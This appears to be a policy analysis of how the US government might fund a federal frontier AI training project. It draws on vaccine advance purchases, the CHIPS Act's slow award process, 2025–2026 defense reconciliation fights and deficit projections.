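The government already has many of the tools for a similar AI program. The Pentagon's 2018 guide to other transaction agreements defines a prototype broadly enough to include a new military use of commercial technology. A frontier model would fit that definition at least as well as 100 million doses of vaccine. The CARES Act's waivers were for the pandemic, but without them an agreement worth more than $500 million would mainly require a senior official's written approval and 30 days' notice to Congress, neither of which would delay a project by much.

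Money would be harder to get. In March 2020, COVID-19 was spreading in the home states of members of Congress, and almost all of them agreed that the government had to spend. They disagree about AI. Some fear that China will overtake the United States, while others worry more about what American companies are building. Even the Iran war funding request has stalled. A sudden event that voters could see, such as a crippling cyberattack by an AI system, might change this quickly, but Congress has heard forecasts of such an event for years and has not been persuaded.

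Congress also put the vaccine money in bills that helped nearly every district. The $27.0 billion for countermeasures and surge capacity was about 8 percent of the CARES Act's appropriations, and hospitals and other health providers received far more. Funding for an AI project would be more likely to pass as a small part of a popular package than as a separate bill.

Vaccines also had a test of success that both the government and the manufacturers accepted. The FDA required at least one well-designed trial showing clear evidence of safety and efficacy, and it had long experience judging such trials. No federal agency has comparable experience with AI models. A contract could require certain test scores, but developers can train a model to do well on published tests without making it much more useful. Before signing a contract, the government would need secret tests, an evaluator the company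 trusted and a way to settle disputes.

Suppose officials solved this and offered $5 billion for a model that met an agreed standard within two years. The agency would need all $5 billion in budget authority when it signed, but it would pay only on delivery and would owe nothing if the training run failed. To build a one-gigawatt cluster instead, it would need $38 billion and would spend most of that before seeing any result. But it would then own the cluster and could train other models on it, whereas if it bought finished models, it would have to pay again for each one.

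An advance purchase might also change very little. Without government orders, drug companies had little reason to make hundreds of millions of doses before they knew whether a vaccine worked, but AI companies already train frontier models at their own expense. An order the size of Pfizer's would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. The government would get the most from an advance purchase if it asked for something the market would not otherwise supply, such as a model trained in a secure facility for classified work.

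The agency would also have to decide what to buy. Unlike a vaccine dose, the same model can be sold to many customers, so the government should not need to pay the full cost of development. If it bought only access, the company could later withdraw the model or restrict its use, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military restrictions illustrates. The agency could ask for a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or for a clause that would let another company run the model if the developer withdrew. Pfizer refused a similar clause when the government had paid for none of the development, and an AI company that had financed its own training run would be in the same position to refuse.

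## The CHIPS Act: from bill to factory payments

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is the closest peacetime precedent for a federal AI project. It provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion, about the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center, to help companies build chip factories. Both parties supported the idea, but lawmakers took 26 months to get from the first bills to a law that funded it. The Department of Commerce then took another 25 months to complete its first factory award. By contrast, Congress approved the first COVID-19 vaccine money in 2020 within 11 days of the White House's request.

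### Two years in Congress

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the first CHIPS bills in June 2020. The United States had about a tenth of the world's chipmaking capacity, down from more than a third in 1990, and could not make the most advanced chips. Congress put a version of the bills into the defense authorization act that became law in January 2021. The act created the program but did not fund it or set a target, as Thomas (2022) recounts in *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*. A chip shortage that forced carmakers to cut production then won the program more supporters, including President Joe Biden.

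Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, decided early in 2021 to attach the chip subsidies to a much larger bill on research and competition with China. He expected the subsidies' popularity to help pass the larger bill, but the bill's other provisions delayed the subsidies. The Senate approved the package by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. The House passed a rival version in February 2022 with a single Republican vote, and a conference committee of 107 members tried to reconcile the two. A former Senate Republican aide quoted in The Hill's *McConnell ultimatum endangers China competition bill* pointed out that no statutory deadline forced the committee to finish.

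On June 30, 2022, the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the package unless Democrats gave up a separate tax, climate and health bill. With 50 Senate seats, Democrats could pass that bill alone through reconciliation, but they needed Republican votes for the chip money.

Two weeks later Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, refused to support the tax and climate parts of the reconciliation bill. Republicans thought they had won. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who had sponsored the original chip bill, told the Senate on July 18 that there was now "an opening" for an agreement, according to the Congressional Record's *Semiconductors* (2022). He also warned that chipmakers would take their factories abroad if Congress did not act within a couple of weeks. On July 13, senators had heard a classified briefing on the security risks, which several found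 alarming.

Schumer had been preparing to offer only the chip money and a tax credit, but a person familiar with the Republicans' discussions doubted that this narrow bill had 60 votes, according to Axios' *How the Senate's CHIPS-plus bill ballooned by billions* (2022). Some Republican senators would support it only if it also did more for science and technology. Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, therefore restored much of the larger package.

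The additions added little to the bill's cost in the short run because most were only authorizations. Axios reported a preliminary official estimate of $79 billion over ten years, though some press reports put the cost at nearly $300 billion. The chip money, the tax credit and a $1.5 billion wireless technology fund account for almost all of the $79 billion. Supporters of an AI project could offer similar authorizations to senators who care more about university research or their own states' laboratories.

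The Senate passed the bill 64 to 33 on July 27. Hours later, Manchin and Schumer announced that they had agreed on a reconciliation bill after all, with $369 billion for climate programs. Cornyn called it a betrayal. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the apparent death of that bill had "freed up at least some of our members" to work on chips, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Mitch McConnell faces rare defeat as U.S. Senate Democrats forge*. House Republican leaders urged their members to vote no, but 24 voted yes, and the chips bill passed 243 to 187 on July 28. Biden signed it on August 9.

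The bill had only four votes to spare in the Senate, so it might well have failed if Manchin and Schumer had announced their agreement a day earlier. By then, most senators had favored chip subsidies for more than a year. An AI project with the same level of support could also wait a year or more for a dispute over an unrelated bill to end.

### Why Congress provided the money in advance

The table shows the appropriations in millions of dollars, as listed by Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023) in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service guide to the act.

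| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factory incentives (Commerce) | 19,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 39,000 |
| Research and development (Commerce) | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Military chip research (Defense) | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Work with foreign governments (State) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
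| Workforce training (National Science Foundation) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 24,000 | 7,525 | 6,825 | 6,650 | 7,150 | 550 | 52,700 |

Biden signed the act with less than two months left in fiscal 2022, but Congress assigned $24 billion to that year so that Commerce could start at once. The rest was advance appropriations for the following years, and the factory money never lapses. Congress also designated the whole amount as emergency spending, although the problem had been building for 30 years. A summary of the bill, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, gives "rapid implementation" as the reason for the emergency money.

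Chipmakers needed this assurance because a factory takes years to build. The program had already been authorized for 19 months without receiving any money, and a company would have been rash to choose a site if funding had depended on future yearly votes. Commerce could also sign large agreements without waiting for later installments. By October 2024, just before Commerce made most of its awards, $34 billion of the $39 billion had become available.

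Although Congress had appropriated the factory money in advance, it later changed how some of it would be used. In 2024 it ordered Commerce to spend $3.5 billion of the money on Secure Enclave, a program to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies, which left $35.5 billion for the other projects.

### A tax credit without a ceiling

Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit for part of their investment if they begin construction before December 31, 2026. The CHIPS Act set the credit at 25 percent of the investment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in the reconciliation law of July 2025. Companies don't compete for the credit or negotiate with Commerce, and its total cost has no limit.

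In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected the CHIPS Act's tax credit to cost $24.3 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. That estimate now looks much too low. By June 2025 the credit was likely to cost more than the grants and loans, and it was the largest subsidy for almost every company, as Advisor Perspectives' *Trump Tax Bill to Boost Biden’s Chip Tax Credit to 30%* (2025) reports.

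The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, projected that increasing the credit would cost $8.6 billion over ten years. The draft it assessed probably raised the rate by only five percentage points, to 30 percent. That would imply about $172 billion of eligible investment, on which a 35 percent credit would cost about $60 billion. If the draft already included the 35 percent rate, the same calculation gives a cost of $30 billion.

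A similar credit for AI clusters would avoid both the yearly appropriations and the long award process described below. A 35 percent credit would cover about $13 billion of a $38 billion cluster. But the government would subsidize whatever companies chose to build, including clusters they would have built anyway, and would gain no right to decide what they trained.

### From signature to contract

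| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since signature |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Biden signs the act | August 2022 | | 0 |
| Commerce invites factory applications | February 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| First preliminary terms | December 2023 | 10 | 16 |
| First final award | September 2024 | 9 | 25 |
| Final awards to TSMC and Intel | November 2024 | 2 | 27 |
| Commerce has paid 42 percent of the money awarded | April 2026 | 17 | 44 |

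The Commerce Department had no office for a program like this, so it had to create one, consult the industry and write a strategy before it could judge applications. In December 2023 it signed a preliminary memorandum of terms with the defense company BAE Systems. The memorandum named an expected sum but did not guarantee it, though news reports often describe it as the first award. After signing such a memorandum, Commerce examined the company's finances and plans and negotiated a final contract. The first final contract went to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, for $123 million.

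The dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) suggest that the presidential election led the Commerce Department to finalize awards faster. The department announced 18 of its first 19 final awards between November 15, 2024, and January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. Companies that received preliminary terms by the end of May 2024 waited four to twelve months for a final award, while those that received them after mid-August waited two to five. Most of the later awards were smaller and perhaps simpler, but Texas Instruments got $1.6 billion in four months, while BAE waited almost a year for $36 million.

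By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded $30.7 billion in direct funding to 19 companies and $5.5 billion in loans. This took 29 months, nearly twice as long as xAI needed to build Colossus 2.

### Payment by milestone

A final award commits Commerce to pay a company only after the company proves that it has met a milestone. Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that every milestone has an expected date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. If the whole project runs past a final deadline, Commerce can demand earlier payments back.

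By April 2026, Commerce had paid $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. Intel had received $7.9 billion of this on special terms, while the other companies had received only 22 percent of their awards. Those companies had met all their due dates, although nine unfinished milestones were behind their expected dates, so the low share is mostly a result of long construction schedules, which run as late as 2033. Commerce has continued to sign awards, and by July 2026 it had committed $31.7 billion, or 89 percent of the money available for factories. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent as much on capital projects about every 15 days as Commerce had paid out by April.

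TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, signed preliminary terms in April 2024 and a final agreement in November for up to $11.6 billion, including about $5 billion in loans. In January 2024, it had delayed production at its second Arizona factory from 2026 to 2027 or later, partly because it did not know how much federal money it would get. In December 2025, media reported that TSMC was moving the start of production from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited customers' demand for AI chips. TSMC still has to meet milestones to receive each payment.

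Intel signed preliminary terms in March 2024 and a final agreement for $7.9 billion that November. Three months later it postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 for lack of demand. Under the original terms, such a delay could have held back payments. But in August 2025, as part of a deal that gave the government a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, Commerce removed the company's remaining milestones. It counted Intel's projects as complete because the company had already spent the amount of the award on eligible costs, and it released the $5.7 billion it had not yet paid. After that, Commerce could no longer withhold money to get the unfinished factories built.

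An AI contract could also tie payments to milestones, such as connecting the power, installing the chips and finishing a training run. As with Pfizer's vaccine order, the company would have to finance most of the work before the government paid it. That would suit Amazon or Microsoft better than a new laboratory with no revenue.

### Did the conditions slow the program?

Congress barred companies from spending the money on dividends or share buybacks and restricted their expansion in countries such as China. The companies also had to make commitments to workers and local communities. If an award exceeded $3 billion, as those to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung did, the president had to certify to Congress that the larger sum was necessary.

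The Biden administration added its own requirements. It judged applications on workforce plans and opportunities for small and disadvantaged suppliers, as well as on national security and finances. Some agreements also required companies to provide childcare for employees. For 27 of the first 40 projects, companies had to share profits above a set level with the government. Officials wanted this to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to get a larger award, and did not expect it to raise much money.

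Critics argued that these demands delayed the factories. One applicant complained in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up reviews, but with some loss of accountability and less progress on Congress's other aims. Samsung also postponed its Texas factory in 2023 while it waited for federal money.

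Many delays had nothing to do with the award conditions. TSMC could not find enough skilled workers to install equipment at its first Arizona factory, and construction unions opposed its plan to bring some from Taiwan. Micron needed federal approval to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands in New York. Amkor, which packages chips, moved its planned Arizona plant after residents objected. Yet chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate first passed the larger bill, according to a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

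The Trump administration dropped the childcare requirements from some agreements, but in the year to July 2026 it awarded only $765 million in direct funding to five more companies. Powerex, a Pennsylvania company, had preliminary terms in November 2024 and seems to have waited about 19 months for its $3 million. These awards are only rough evidence of how much the conditions slowed the program, because the administration also had less money left to award and had begun asking companies for shares. The conditions probably lengthened negotiations by some months, but the new office, the financial reviews and the factories' own problems seem to have caused more of the delay.

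A federal AI project would attract similar demands. Members of Congress might ask for limits on water use, protection from higher electricity bills, safety testing or union labor. Any of these could be worthwhile, but the agency would need staff to negotiate and check each one. A company that can finance a cluster privately might turn down the subsidy to avoid the conditions.

### A new president reopens the awards

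In March 2025, President Trump called on Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce the debt or for something else, but Congress did not. Later that month he created an office to negotiate better terms than Biden had. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators in June that federal money should cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. Only 2 of the 40 projects had awards worth 5 percent or less of their cost.

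The signed factory awards largely survived. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly canceled or reduced. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4 percent of their planned investment by promising to invest more of their own money, and Micron received another $275 million. But GAO found that Commerce had amended its agreements with 14 companies by April 2026. Commerce loosened workforce requirements for nine of them and removed profit-sharing from two projects. It also gave one company two more years to finish two projects so that the company could add a project elsewhere.

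Intel had less freedom to refuse. In August 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer asked it for shares in return for grants it had already won. He warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to the company's notes of the call. According to a summary for the board, he added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes these court documents, which WIRED first reported.

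A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's board and the government in a Delaware federal court in April 2026, and the court has scheduled a hearing for December 10. Paisner claims that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Intel has warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could undo the arrangement.

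The research program fared much worse. Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research center. In August 2025 the department declared the agreement void, arguing that officials had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast had already recruited 200 member companies and universities and chosen sites for laboratories. It dismissed all its staff in September. Commerce later ended two more awards, one because it did not fit the administration's priorities. The three cancellations came to $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided for the program.

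GAO estimates that the government lost at least two years of planning and $64 million in closing costs when plans for the research center changed. By July 2026 Commerce had spent only about 5 percent of the research money. It also stopped paying one company that had a $100 million award for research on chip packaging. The company met its milestones from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, and then stopped work.

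Commerce has started giving the research money to individual companies instead, usually in return for shares. Its first three awards under the new approach totaled $900 million, including $500 million to SandboxAQ for using AI to develop chipmaking materials. It had also planned about $2 billion for quantum computing. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent for another $874 million (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026). Larger sums have been slow to reach final contracts. In October it completed awards of up to $389 million for four companies (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). In November it completed one of up to $38 million for the quantum computing company Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

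Advance appropriations protected the CHIPS program from later votes in Congress, but they also left a new president with billions of dollars to redirect. An AI project would face the same risk if it outlasted one administration. A company with a signed contract, a half-built cluster and local jobs at stake would be in a fairly strong position, though a new administration can still press for different terms, as it did with Intel. A government laboratory or research consortium would be easier to close, especially if it had spent little and few voters depended on it.

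The next presidential term begins in January 2029. If Congress funded an AI project in mid-2027 and the agency running it worked at Commerce's pace, the agency would sign its first final contract in the summer of 2029, under a president who might not want the project. To finish before the new term began, the agency would have to sign contracts within months and build about as fast as xAI did at Colossus 2.

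## Extra defense money and the deficit, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 Congress used reconciliation to give the Pentagon about $157 billion on top of its regular budget, a little over four months after the House first voted on a plan for it. In April 2026 the White House asked for another $350 billion through reconciliation, but by early December Congress had provided none of it. The request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, more than the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt cluster costs. The request is probably the closest any administration has come to asking Congress for a frontier cluster.

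### How reconciliation works

Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, which the House and Senate must adopt in identical form. The resolution is a plan and not a law, so the president doesn't sign it. The Senate can adopt it by a simple majority because federal law limits debate on it to 50 hours.

In the resolution, Congress gives instructions to particular committees. It might, for example, instruct the Armed Services Committee to write legislation that adds no more than $150 billion to deficits over ten years. These are authorizing committees, not appropriations committees, but in a reconciliation bill they can provide money directly, and it counts as mandatory spending. The budget committees then combine their legislation into one bill.

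The Senate can debate that bill for only 20 hours and can pass it with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. After that, senators can still offer amendments and vote on them one after another, often through the night. Amendments must be relevant to the bill, so each additional committee instructed to write part of it gives the minority another subject on which to force awkward votes.

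The Byrd rule limits what the bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous", and it comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to a change in policy. The rule also covers provisions outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote them, deficit increases by a committee that has missed its target, changes to Social Security, and deficit increases after the years the resolution covers, usually ten. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

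Money for a cluster would probably survive the Byrd rule, since buying chips plainly changes federal spending. The US-China commission's other requests would be more likely to be struck, because broad authority for multiyear contracts, a priority rating for AI supplies and exemptions from procurement law are mainly changes in policy. A permanent laboratory could also violate the rule's limit on deficits after the ten-year budget window, unless its funding ended within the window or Congress found matching savings.

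Republicans met the same obstacle in 2026 with a bill to require proof of citizenship for voter registration. Senate rules kept the requirement itself out of reconciliation, so House Speaker Mike Johnson proposed grants to states that adopted it, according to Roll Call's *Timeline at risk for next GOP reconciliation package* (2026). An AI bill could similarly attach security or testing conditions to federal money, but those conditions would bind only companies that wanted the money.

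In practice, each fiscal year's budget resolution yields one spending bill, so a majority party gets roughly one chance a year to pass such a bill and has to agree on what to use it for.

### The $157 billion that passed

After the 2024 election, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and many of the tax cuts they had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. They put the extra defense money in the same bill that extended the tax cuts.

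| Step | Date in 2025 | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---:|
| House adopts its version of the budget resolution | February 25 | |
| Both chambers agree on the resolution | April 10 | 6 weeks |
| House passes the bill | May 22 | 6 weeks |
| Senate passes an amended bill | July 1 | 6 weeks |
| House accepts the Senate's version | July 3 | 2 days |
| President Trump signs it | July 4 | 1 day |

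That is half the time the regular defense bill for fiscal 2026 took, and a small fraction of the 26 months the CHIPS Act took. The House passed the bill by only one vote in May, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie in the Senate.

Defense was a small part of the law. CRFB (2026), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reports that the whole law will add $4.7 trillion to the debt, about 30 times the defense money. A Republican who wanted the tax cuts had to accept the defense money too, much as members of Congress in 2020 approved vaccine money inside a far larger relief bill. Little of the money was for AI. One of the larger AI items was $250 million for Cyber Command, the military's computer warfare headquarters, enough to rent a one-gigawatt cluster for about 11 days.

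The Pentagon can obligate the money through fiscal 2029, but it assigned nearly all of it to fiscal 2026. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* includes about $152 billion of it in that year's total. MeriTalk reports that Republican lawmakers criticized the department for using up the money at once when they had meant it to last much longer.

Assigning money to a year's budget doesn't obligate it. CSIS reports that a year after the law passed, part of its more than $150 billion was still unobligated, and Democratic senators asked why the Pentagon needed more. The late deadline probably explains much of the delay, since contracting officers had until September 2029 to sign. Much of the money was also for ships, missile defense and new production capacity, which need designs and negotiated prices before a contract, and some was for backing loans. A cluster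 might go faster because companies already sell most of its parts, but it would be subject to the same contracting rules, which the law did not change.

A training cluster started with reconciliation money could end up half-funded. Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, faces the same risk. The 2025 reconciliation law gave it about $25 billion. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $17.5 billion more, but put only $398 million of that in the regular budget and left the rest to another reconciliation bill. According to CSIS, the general in charge warned that a lack of funding in fiscal 2027 would prevent further development.

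### The $350 billion request

On April 3, 2026, the White House sent Congress a $1.5 trillion defense request for fiscal 2027, 44 percent more than the year before. Of this, $1.15 trillion was in regular appropriations and $350 billion was in reconciliation. Breaking Defense's *Trump proposes $1.5 trillion defense budget, banking on $350 billion from reconciliation* reports that the administration split the request because a bill passed with only Republican votes would avoid Democrats' decades-old demand for an increase in domestic programs with every increase in defense.

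Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said officials had deliberately put important priorities in the reconciliation part for more flexibility in how and when to spend the money. About 70 percent of that money would have gone to accounts managed by the secretary of defense's office, with little public detail on its use. This flexibility is close to ideal for buying fast-changing hardware such as AI chips, and much greater than the project-by-project tables in the fiscal 2026 act allow. CSIS points out that it also makes the spending harder for Congress to oversee.

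The largest category was $113 billion for the defense industrial base, including critical minerals. The second largest was about $103 billion for new technology and autonomous systems, which MeriTalk breaks down as follows.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Small drones and the factories to make them | 53.6 |
| "Sovereign" AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | 2.4 |
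| Projects to speed up military use of AI | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

The $46 billion would buy about 1.2 gigawatts, the capacity of Colossus 2. The administration described the infrastructure as a "unified, government-owned AI architecture" to replace fragmented computing systems. That sounds more like a network of data centers where the military would run finished models on its own data than one large site capable of a frontier training run, though it could mean either.

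The money might also have arrived slowly. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the drone money was meant to cover five years. He said the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion of it in the first year and "not really change their plan at all". If officials had spread the AI infrastructure money the same way, it would have paid for about a quarter of a gigawatt a year.

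### What Congress did with it

| Date in 2026 | Step | Defense money, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---:|
| April | White House request for reconciliation | 350 |
| June | Second reconciliation law, for immigration enforcement | 0 |
| June | Request for a supplemental, mostly for the Iran war | 67.1 for the Pentagon, of 87.6 in all |
| July | House adopts a budget resolution | 60 |
| August | Senate cancels the vote on its own version | 60 |
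| November | Senate appropriators move some reconciliation items into their draft of the regular bill | nearly 69 |

The June law shows that reconciliation could still work. Republicans adopted a budget resolution in April and two months later passed about $70 billion for immigration enforcement, a purpose they agreed on. The money covered the immigration agencies through the rest of Trump's term. But the law used up the fiscal 2026 resolution, so extra defense money had to wait for a new one.

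The House resolution in July offered defense $60 billion, about a sixth of what the president wanted. It also included $13 billion for intelligence, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for voter identification measures, bringing the total to $95 billion. According to Defense One, the defense money would mainly have replaced munitions and paid for other needs in the supplemental request. The AI infrastructure had in effect been dropped from the plan by then.

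The supplemental had not advanced in Congress. Its Pentagon share included over $17 billion for operations, training, lost equipment and other direct needs of the war, and about $46 billion to speed up the purchase of new capabilities. That $46 billion included $21 billion for munitions and almost $12 billion for drones, satellites, "advanced computing" and other priorities. The request was well above the cost of the war, which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth put at $37.5 billion on July 21. Including computing in a war request gave Democrats who opposed the war a reason to oppose the computing too. Republicans then tried to move most of the request into reconciliation.

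On the night of August 7, Senate leaders canceled a planned first vote on their version of the resolution because they didn't have the votes (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026). Trump agreed on the phone to give them until autumn.

The Senate appropriators' draft in November included nearly $69 billion of the money that the White House had wanted through reconciliation, with priority for Golden Dome, drones and munitions, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The draft kept to roughly the president's total for regular appropriations, so other military programs would have to shrink. House appropriators had offered less money for new technology. Their bill includes $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was to receive the $53.6 billion for drones, as MeriTalk reports.

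### Who objected, and why

House Republicans could lose only one or two of their members on a party-line vote, so a small group could stop the bill. Several groups objected and wanted incompatible changes.

**Members opposed to deficits** wanted the extra money only if equal savings offset it. In June the board of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, demanded "strict dollar-for-dollar and year-for-year spending cuts". In November Jodey Arrington, the retiring chairman of the House Budget Committee, said the Senate's emerging $350 billion plan could not pass the House without cuts. Eli Crane, an Arizona member of the caucus, said he wanted to fund the military but objected to adding the cost to the debt each time. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports both men's views.

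Senators facing elections feared the votes that such savings would require. Health care was the obvious place to cut, but a bill that cut health programs would have allowed amendments on that subject, including attempts to reverse the 2025 Medicaid cuts. Senate leaders therefore gave no instruction to the Finance Committee, which handles health programs. They still gave instructions to 11 committees, compared with four in the House, to avoid disputes over jurisdiction. This left Democrats plenty of other subjects for difficult amendments three months before the midterms. Some senators also opposed the voter identification measures.

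Defense hawks objected that the compromise's $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies was too little (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). Raising that figure would have lost the support of more members who cared about the deficit.

Appropriators objected to funding defense through reconciliation. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called it a "terrible risk" to fund top priorities this way. Mitch McConnell, who chairs its defense subcommittee, warned that reconciliation could not replace yearly appropriations, and the House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". They had good reason to worry that programs might lose funding, but they also stood to lose influence, because other committees write reconciliation bills.

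Democrats opposed both the war and the size of the budget, and Republicans needed their votes to pass the supplemental and the regular bills. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the Pentagon "can't possibly spend responsibly" half a trillion dollars more. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee objected mainly to adding $234 billion in the House's regular defense bill while cutting domestic programs by almost $13 billion in other bills.

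Few of these objections were about AI or drones, but new technology had little support. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programs like the drone effort "don't employ a lot of people who vote", unlike existing production lines in Texas, California and elsewhere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, suggested that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon could give up some expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. But the House bill forbids the Pentagon from ending several established aircraft programs, including the Black Hawk helicopter.

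After the midterms, Republicans no longer had an election to fear, but the other problems remained. In mid-November, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he wanted to explore working with Democrats on the money, while keeping reconciliation as an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that anything smaller would have to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. House leaders canceled a procedural vote because 14 Republicans didn't turn up. At the start of December, Republicans still had no supplemental, no regular defense bill and no budget resolution adopted by both chambers. Trapnell reports that the White House was instead asking for extra defense money in the next stopgap.

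### The deficit in figures

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress, published the projections below in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026). They are in billions of dollars by fiscal year, except for the last row.

| | 2025 (actual) | 2026 | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 5,235 | 5,596 | 5,885 | 8,301 |
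| Outlays | 7,010 | 7,449 | 7,772 | 11,416 |
| Discretionary outlays | 1,872 | 1,880 | 1,882 | 2,244 |
| Defense part of discretionary outlays | 893 | 885 | 901 | 1,100 |
| Net interest | 970 | 1,039 | 1,108 | 2,144 |
| Deficit | 1,775 | 1,853 | 1,887 | 3,115 |
| Debt held by the public | 30,172 | 32,095 | 34,005 | 56,152 |
| Discretionary share of outlays | 27% | 25% | 24% | 20% |

Fiscal 2026 turned out worse, with a deficit of $2 trillion by CBO's October estimate and net interest up 11 percent on the year before, as Revell (2026) reports in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*. The main surprise was tariff revenue, which fell about $250 billion short of expectations after the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, according to CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026). CRFB's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year,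 We Estimate* (2026) estimates that debt held by the public reached about 100 percent of GDP, a level previously exceeded only in 1945 and 1946.

The federal government now spends more on interest than on defense. The House Budget Committee (2026) calculates that interest takes 19 percent of federal revenue, up from 9 percent in 2021, and projects that the share will reach 26 percent in 2036. A member of Congress who votes for an AI project in 2027 would therefore be adding to an interest bill that is already growing faster than almost anything else in the budget.

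### What $100 billion a year would add

Suppose the government spent $100 billion a year on AI from fiscal 2027 to 2036, a little less than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would provide today, and borrowed all of it. CBO expects ten-year Treasury notes to pay about 4.3 percent over most of this period. If the agency spends the money evenly through each year, it borrows that year's $100 billion for six months on average. The added interest in any year is then:

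4.3% × (debt added in earlier years + half of this year's $100 billion)

Interest in the first year is 4.3 percent of $50 billion, or about $2 billion. In the second year it is 4.3 percent of $152 billion, or $6.5 billion, because the government also pays interest on what it borrowed in the first year. The results below are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Added spending | Added interest | Added deficit | Total debt added so far |
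|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 100 | 2 | 102 | 102 |
| 2029 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 320 |
| 2031 | 100 | 21 | 121 | 557 |
| 2036 | 100 | 49 | 149 | 1,244 |

Interest rates could easily be higher. CRFB notes that the ten-year rate has reached 4.8 percent, and at that rate the added interest in 2036 would be $56 billion. A project that ended after three years would leave $320 billion of debt and cost about $14 billion a year in interest from then on. A single $38 billion cluster would cost $1.6 billion a year in interest. Supporters of the project would certainly point out that the calculation leaves out any tax revenue from faster economic growth.

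These sums are modest for the Treasury. The project would raise the 2027 deficit from 5.7 to 6.0 percent of GDP and account for about 2 percent of the debt by 2036. CRFB estimates that the fiscal 2026 deficit exceeded CBO's February projection by $135 billion, an ordinary forecasting error that is larger than the project's annual cost of $100 billion. The government borrowed the difference without trouble, which suggests that it could also afford the AI project.

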